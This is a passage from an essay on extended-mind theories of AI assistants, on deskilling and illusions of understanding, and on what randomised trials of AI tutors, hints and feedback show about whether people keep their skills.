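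One reply is that part of a mind can be unreliable. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto whose notebook wrongly gives the address as 51st Street. The twin has a false belief and walks to the wrong place, just as a person with a faulty memory would. This reply saves the theory, but it also means that an assistant could be part of someone's mind without being good for them.

Another reply is to drop the requirement of automatic trust. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* favours the term "AI extenders", from Hernández-Orallo and Vold, for systems that extend people's abilities whether or not people trust them automatically. Extenders have their own risks, including dependency, manipulation, and loss of the ability they extend. This reply seems right about trust, since people also doubt their own memories when enough depends on them. Someone who goes back to check that the oven is off still regards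 the memory as their own. But people seem to be bad at telling which of an assistant's answers to doubt.

*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) argues that an AI system can become part of a person's thinking if the two adapt to each other, the system does the same job as a mental process, and each affects the other. According to the paper, critics who disagree must either name something measurable that is still missing or reject functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the job it does. The user's control over the system is one candidate, because a company can change an assistant's answers without the user's agreement, and the effect would be measurable.

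The trials still matter even if an assistant is part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers expect people to do worse when they lose a tool they think with, just as they would if they lost part of the brain. But the Turkish pupils who had used an answer-giving assistant did worse after losing it than pupils who had never had one. That disadvantage is real even if the theory is right, though the theory gives a reason to care less about it if the assistant will always be available.

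The theory also affects how we should judge taking away someone's assistant. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if an assistant only supports a person's reasoning from outside, a company that disrupts it needs a justification in proportion to what the person loses.

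### System 0 and System 3

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, an external AI system that people consult, which can support or replace their own reasoning. Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues had already proposed a System 0 in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (2024). It consists of the AI systems to which people outsource mental tasks. In later work they stress that it acts before people start to think, by selecting and arranging what reaches them. A map app acts as System 0 when it selects which restaurants to show someone. If the person then asks an assistant to choose between two of them, the assistant acts as System 3.

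In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) defend System 0 against its rival. They argue that cognitive surrender is ordinary deference, like accepting a doctor's diagnosis, and that people would probably follow a confident human adviser's wrong answers just as often. This would be easy to test by giving people the same answers and telling half of them that a person wrote them. They also find it inconsistent to say both that AI is a system of the mind and that people surrender to it, because nobody surrenders to part of themselves.

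They fear what they call cognitive colonisation, which they consider worse than surrender. It happens when AI becomes part of how someone thinks but an outside company chose its aims, which the person can't see and would reject on reflection. The person takes the resulting judgements for their own, so there is no outside authority to resist. For example, an app built to keep people scrolling might shape what they find interesting.

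Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues' best evidence for cognitive colonisation is an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), in which people made simulated medical diagnoses with help from a biased AI system and kept making the same kind of error after the help ended. But a student who learns a mistake from a textbook also repeats it without the book, and nobody concludes that the book is part of the student's mind. The experiment shows that people can learn an AI system's biases, which is worrying, but ordinary learning explains it. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues accept that nobody has yet cleanly isolated cognitive colonisation, and they suggest studying how people cope when their AI tools suddenly stop working.

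System 3 applies when someone asks an assistant a question, and System 0 applies when someone reads whatever a feed or an AI search summary puts first. The same person can have both habits. Neither label settles whether the AI is literally part of the person's mind.

### Illusions of understanding

People may also mistake what an assistant can explain for what they understand themselves. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand the world better than they do. Crockett fears that scientists will be "producing more while understanding less".

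Scientific American's interview *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* describes three such illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people assume they understand something because someone else in their community does. Research has found that search engines can similarly make people think they know what they can only look up. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists mistake the questions AI can answer for all the questions worth asking. In the illusion of objectivity, they assume that AI has no point of view or that it represents every point of view.

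Messeri and Crockett also expect AI to make science more uniform, because researchers will choose questions that suit the tools and because AI will replace people who would have approached problems differently. More accurate AI would not remove either risk.

A defender of the extended mind could reply that the first illusion isn't an illusion. If Otto knows the address because it is in his notebook, perhaps someone with an assistant knows how vaccines work. But understanding vaccines also involves being able to notice when an explanation is wrong and to apply the idea to a new disease. Someone who can do this only by asking the assistant again can't tell whether its second answer is any better than its first.

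### Does the saved effort go to harder questions?

Defenders of AI also argue that people who hand over routine work can spend their effort on harder questions. This is true only if AI saves time, people spend that time on more demanding work, and they still have the skills to do it.

Scientists are a favourable case, because they are highly trained and usually want to work on hard questions. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of this time back into research. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that 89 per cent of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that time checking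 still gains more than five hours.

It is less clear whether this time produces more discoveries. About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. And 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, and AI increases the number it generates from 12 to 30. It will still test only ten, so it will discover more only if it gets better at choosing which to test.

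More ideas can help with that choice if some of them are better. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how the microbiologist José Penadés gave an AI agent a problem that his team had spent most of a decade solving. Within two days it suggested five explanations, and the one it ranked first was the team's own unpublished conclusion. Having that idea at the start could have saved them years, though they would still have had to test it. The survey's co-leader, Mihai Codreanu, acknowledged in an interview in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the survey did not measure the quality of scientists' hypotheses.

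Most of the scientists said that AI was making research in their field broader and more ambitious, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. These are self-reports from scientists recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

Publication records show a similar pattern. Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026) reports that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as others. According to Huxiu's *AI for Science最难学会的，是换一个问题* (2026), the study covered 41.3 million papers and associated AI with a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics and 22 per cent less interaction between scientists. The study covers AI tools in general, not just assistants, and scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive already. Still, the range of topics should have grown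 if AI were mainly freeing scientists to explore neglected questions.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the analysis found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they call hardest. This is consistent with scientists keeping the hard problems for themselves, but the sessions can't show whether they spend the time they save on those problems.

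Scientists also hand over to AI some decisions about what to study, not only routine work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. When exploring new directions, scientists often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

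The survey therefore supports the first part of the argument, that AI saves experts time that they put back into work, better than the claim that they move on to harder questions. It also provides no evidence about students, many of whom use AI to finish homework sooner and may not yet have the skills that harder questions require.

### What is unaided ability worth?

If an assistant is always available, people may reasonably ask why they should be able to manage without it. One answer is insurance, because phones run out of power and companies raise prices or withdraw products. As insurance, a skill is worth keeping when:

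chance of needing it × cost of not having it > cost of keeping it up

Suppose someone would have to practise for ten hours a year to stay good at reading maps, and they lose half an hour about once a year when their phone fails. Practice would take far more time than it saved. For an airline pilot, a failure is rarer but could kill hundreds of people, so regular practice is well worth the time. Practice also matters less when people can relearn a skill quickly, like the doctoral student who needed only half an hour to recover what they had forgotten about R.

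People also need some ability to judge what an assistant produces. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives the example of a researcher who delegates a literature review and then has to check whether the AI missed conflicting evidence. That is hard without knowing the field. But checking can take much less skill than doing the work. A diner can tell that a meal is burnt without being able to cook, and a programmer can run code to see whether it works. The need to judge AI output is a reason to keep the skills used in checking, which may be only some of the skills needed to do the work.

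Autonomy is another reason. A person who can't form a political opinion without a company's assistant depends on that company's goodwill, even if it never abuses its position. If the assistant is part of the person's mind, the dependence is worse, because the company controls part of how they think. People also depend on doctors and electricity suppliers, but laws and competition limit what those can do to them. Autonomy therefore requires people to keep only the skills they would need to criticise a provider or leave it.

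Finally, people may value an ability for its own sake. Many still play chess although computers play it far better, and someone may enjoy working out a proof more than reading one. This gives them a reason to keep the skill, but it doesn't follow that schools should make everyone learn it. Some people think reasoning for oneself is part of any good life, whether or not a person enjoys it, and no experiment could settle whether they are right.

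### Which skills can people let go?

Losing a skill is not always a harm. Keeping one takes time that people could spend learning something else, and nobody can keep every skill. Clark and Chalmers add that brains develop around the language and tools people grow up with. On their view, a person who thinks with pen and paper and can't recite an epic from memory isn't damaged.

A skill seems safe to give up if losing the tool that replaces it would do little damage, if people can notice the tool's mistakes without the skill, and if they don't need the skill to learn or do other things they care about. They should also be willing to give it up once they understand what they would lose. The table applies the first three conditions to some examples.

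| Skill | Damage if the tool fails | Can people spot errors without the skill? | Do other skills depend on it? | Let it go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering phone numbers | Small, except in an emergency | Yes, the wrong person answers | No | Yes, apart from one or two numbers |
| Formatting references | Small | Yes, by checking a style guide | No | Yes |
| Writing routine computer code | Depends on the job | Partly, by running it | Yes, for programmers | Depends on the job |
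| Estimating whether a number is plausible | Moderate | No, estimating is how they spot errors | Yes, in science and personal finance | No |
| Judging whether an argument is sound | Large | No | Yes, nearly all reasoning | No |

The answer can differ for adults and children. An accountant who stops doing long division still understands what division is, but a child who never learns it may struggle with algebra. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) start from the idea of extended cognition but conclude that generative AI risks reducing students' mental activity, because it is likely to do the work for them.

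Writing is a hard case because people write for different reasons. A manager loses little by having an AI assistant announce a change of meeting room. But Clark and Chalmers mention a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes. If an assistant wrote her first draft, she might save a morning's work but miss the ideas she would have developed by writing it herself.

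## Can assistants be built and used so that people keep their skills?

A philosopher who develops her ideas by writing could write the first draft herself and then ask an assistant to criticise it. She would save less time than if the assistant wrote the draft, but she would still do the thinking she cares about. Many researchers suspect that an assistant's effect on people's skills depends on who does the mental work. If they are right, people could keep their skills without giving up assistants or adopting the limits on accuracy that Acemoglu and colleagues proposed.

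### Ways to leave the work with the user

Fan considers this idea about mental work well supported but not yet established, because experiments have randomly assigned the kind of help people get but not how much they think. A student given hints may click through them without thinking, and one given a finished solution may check every line.

An assistant can give hints before answers, ask for an attempt first, comment on work the user has already done, or tell users how much they are handing over. The best-known result is for hints, which prevented most or all of the loss that answers caused in the Turkish school trial. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. People can also bypass the hints by opening another assistant that gives answers.

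Users can change the help they get by asking differently. In their study of board-game puzzles, Li and colleagues rewrote real messages to an assistant. The assistant gave more direct answers when they turned a message into a request for the next move, and explained more about the position when they turned it into a question about the previous move. In the Othello study, people who explained their own thinking in at least 40 per cent of their messages later played better alone than people who had never had AI. This is only a correlation, because people chose how to talk to the assistant.

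### Showing people what they hand over

Maier and colleagues tested whether people would hand over less work to an assistant if they could see how much they were handing over. They had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then solve six new ones alone. Most practised with an assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only on request.

After each practice problem, some people saw a short AI-written note about how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding. Others earned points that depended on how much help they took. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the full answer.

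| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Later problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

When the groups are combined, feedback reduced requests for full answers from about 16 to 12 per cent of problems and raised unassisted scores from about 60 to 66 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant on the one-sided test that the researchers had chosen in advance, which counts only effects in the expected direction, but would have narrowly missed significance on the more usual two-sided test.

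The drop in requests can't easily explain the whole improvement in scores, because it was less than half an answer per person over nine problems. People who asked for more answers did worse on the test, but even if asking for answers caused all of that difference, a rough calculation suggests the drop would explain only about half of the improvement. The notes may also have made people pay more attention to the problems.

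The points made people use the assistant less, but had no clear effect on requests for full answers or on later scores. The points had no cash value, so a reward that people cared about might work better.

People who got feedback scored about the same as people who had practised without an assistant. Feedback may therefore prevent a loss, but there was no evidence in this experiment that it makes practising with an assistant better than practising alone. People who used the assistant without feedback also showed no detectable harm, perhaps because they had to ask for a full answer. Fewer than 40 per cent of them ever did, whereas 61 per cent of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment mainly asked for answers.

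### Practice first, feedback afterwards

General prompts to reflect seem to work less well than specific feedback. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback on their work. The odds of students revising their work were about three times as high after direct advice as after prompts that only encouraged reflection. Feedback that combined the two led to the most revision. Novices often failed to turn the reflective prompts into action, which fits the Bjorks' warning that a difficulty helps only learners who can overcome it. But students can revise an essay by following instructions without learning much, so revision rates are weak evidence about skill.

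In a larger experiment, people did all of the work and AI judged it. For *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 people to have three short conversations each, comforting a different AI character each time about a problem such as losing a job. Between conversations, some people got personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched short training videos, some got both, and some got neither.

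The coach raised people's scores by 0.98 standard deviations compared with practice alone, the videos by 0.55, and the two together by 1.26. The coach advised people to acknowledge feelings, ask questions, and avoid giving unsolicited advice. People rarely copied its suggested phrases. Coaching alone did not make their replies significantly more alike, but people who had watched the videos, with or without the coach, gave slightly more similar replies in the last conversation.

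A language model did the scoring using the principles the coach taught, which may have inflated the gain, but human raters mostly agreed with its judgements. The researchers estimate that an independent observer would prefer a typical coached person's later conversation about two-thirds of the time. The experiment took one session, so it can't show whether people were still better at comforting others a month later.

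The evidence for making people work alone before they can use AI is weaker. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook alone, an AI tutor they could use only after reading independently, or an unrestricted AI tutor. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the unrestricted tutor improved learning. Reading a chapter first is different from attempting a problem first, but the result suggests that a compulsory delay isn't always necessary.

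### Tutors in real courses

AI tutors have done well in short trials. In a Harvard trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025), undergraduates took one physics lesson in an active-learning class and another with an AI tutor built for the course. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, according to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), but they were tested straight after the lesson. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions.

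Results from longer trials in ordinary courses conflict. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Gemini in about half their maths lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, teachers introduced the topic, had pupils work on it in pairs with Gemini, and then led a discussion. Pupils in these classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a maths test than pupils in the other classes (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google helped to run the trial of its own product, but hired an outside company to write and score the tests.

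In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low studied pupils who were behind in maths at 18 middle schools. Randomly chosen year groups spent their catch-up sessions on the online practice platform Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints instead of answers. Over a school year, these pupils' scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than those of pupils in other year groups. The program cost about $15 per pupil per year, so this small gain may be good value.

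The gain doesn't show that the AI tutor helped, because earlier research found similar gains from Khan Academy without AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the platform's founder, Sal Khan, stresses a larger estimate of 0.14 for pupils who took part for a full year, but that estimate also covers the whole program, not just the AI tutor.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI tutoring built into courses at a US university. Access to the tutor lowered students' final grades.

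A fourth trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and the researchers randomly assigned each class to use them immediately or wait a term. The tools included practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and role-plays with simulated clients. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally, and by 0.32 when each student counted equally.

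Students in the classes that waited could still use ChatGPT at home. The trial therefore compares designed tools with whatever AI students were already using, and part of the gain may have come from replacing worse uses of AI. The researchers also left out ten sets of class results because students could have used AI in the assessments. This exclusion was sensible but unplanned.

### Why the tutor trials disagree

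Li, Bray and colleagues think the difference lies in who designs the tool, because instructors know their students and can adjust it as they go. Teachers also planned the lessons in Sierra Leone. But a teacher's presence is not enough. Tennessee pupils had a teacher or specialist in the room, yet the typical pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5 per cent of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

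Pupils in Sierra Leone used AI far more, for about 15 hours on average, because the lessons were built around it. They also seem to have gained more from each hour. Google estimates a gain of 0.016 standard deviations per hour of Gemini use, while Oreopoulos and Low estimate 0.007 per hour of Khan Academy practice. The comparison is rough, since the pupils and tests differed, but it suggests that time spent isn't the whole explanation. Low use alone also can't explain why grades fell at the US university, because a tutor that students ignore should leave their grades unchanged.

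The pupils' starting points may also matter. In Sierra Leone, pupils who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while those who started one below gained about 0.06. The Tennessee program served only pupils who were behind, so a small gain there would fit this pattern. The comparison groups also differed. Many pupils in Tennessee's other year groups used different practice software, while the comparison pupils in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons in a country with few qualified teachers.

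Finally, the trials measured different things. Course grades, unlike supervised exams, often include homework, and students without the official tutor may have done theirs with ChatGPT. A tutor that withholds answers could then look harmful even if its users learned more, though there are no comparable exam results to confirm this.

### Do people choose the harder mode?

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer a study mode that asks questions to guide the user's own reasoning. The Sierra Leone trial used Gemini's version, Guided Learning, and pupils were mainly trying to get direct answers in only 5 per cent of the conversations. But the researchers had locked every account to that mode. The trial therefore shows that pupils can learn with Guided Learning in a lesson, but not that they would choose it for homework when they could easily switch to the ordinary mode.

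Evidence from Tennessee suggests that many pupils wouldn't use an AI tutor even if they had one. Pupils there could ask Khan Academy's tutor for help whenever they were stuck, but most of the time they didn't. Sal Khan told Chalkbeat that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but pupils used it no more than before.

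*Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor in American elementary schools. Nearly half of the children assigned to use it alone never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding a human tutor to keep children engaged raised use by one to four minutes a week but did not improve their reading.

Requiring people to use a tutor may work better. In another experiment in the same Tennessee district, Oreopoulos and colleagues varied whether pupils had to consult an AI tutor after a mistake. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but a week later the estimated benefit was small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

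### Do companies have a reason to offer it?

Companies that sell to schools have a reason to show that their products help pupils learn. Google promotes the Sierra Leone results to teachers in *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* and cites them on a product page for Google Cloud. A school is also a better customer for a product designed to help pupils learn than a student in a hurry, because the school can lock accounts to a study mode.

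Companies face different pressure when students choose their own assistants. If one assistant responds with questions and another writes the essay, many students will use the second one the night before a deadline. Denton and colleagues' point about user ratings also applies here, because a student who wanted an answer may rate a good hint badly. A company can offer an optional study mode without losing many users, but the students who most want to avoid work can ignore it.

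OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, leaves a similar choice to users. Under the spec, models should respect users' autonomy and follow their instructions within limits the company sets, so someone who asks for a finished answer would usually get one, unless the context shows that they want to learn. Respecting a person's choice and protecting their ability to think unaided both support their agency, but here they conflict.

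### What schools can change

Some schools restrict AI. One district that is trying to limit screen time tells teachers that extra help for struggling pupils must come from a human, according to LA School Report. New York City was still deciding how to use AI teaching tools in September 2026, according to Chalkbeat's newsletter. Neither case comes with evidence about what pupils learned. A rule against using AI at home is also hard to enforce.

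Students have less to gain from copying an answer if they earn marks by explaining their reasoning aloud. *What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a university probability course in which some students still handed in homework, but earned that part of their grade in small-group tutorials. Other students had graded homework, and staff advised them not to use AI. The tutorial students learned more, as measured by in-class exams, but they may also have spent more time on the subject, since the other students could skip their weekly help sessions.

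### Practices that evidence supports

| Practice | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Let teachers design and lead the use of AI in lessons | Moderate. Two large randomised trials found gains, but the AI came with other changes to teaching. |
| Practise first, then get specific AI feedback | Moderate for immediate improvement. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues found a large gain but did not test whether it lasted. |
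| Use hints instead of full answers while learning | Moderate for avoiding a loss, weak for learning more than with a textbook. |
| Show people how much work they are handing over | Limited. One experiment found a modest benefit that was close to the threshold for significance. |
| Explain your reasoning to the assistant and ask about your last step | Limited. It goes with better unassisted performance but may not cause it. |
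| Base marks on supervised or spoken work | Limited for learning, though supervision clearly makes copying harder. |
| Require work alone before AI help | Mixed. Most instructors in the successful 19-university trial did this, but nobody isolated its effect, and Fischer and colleagues' experiment doesn't favour a compulsory delay. |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were learning something. An experienced programmer or lawyer who wants to keep a skill could do some of their work without an assistant, as airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Research on memory gives good reason to expect this to help, but none of these trials tested how often an expert would need to do it.
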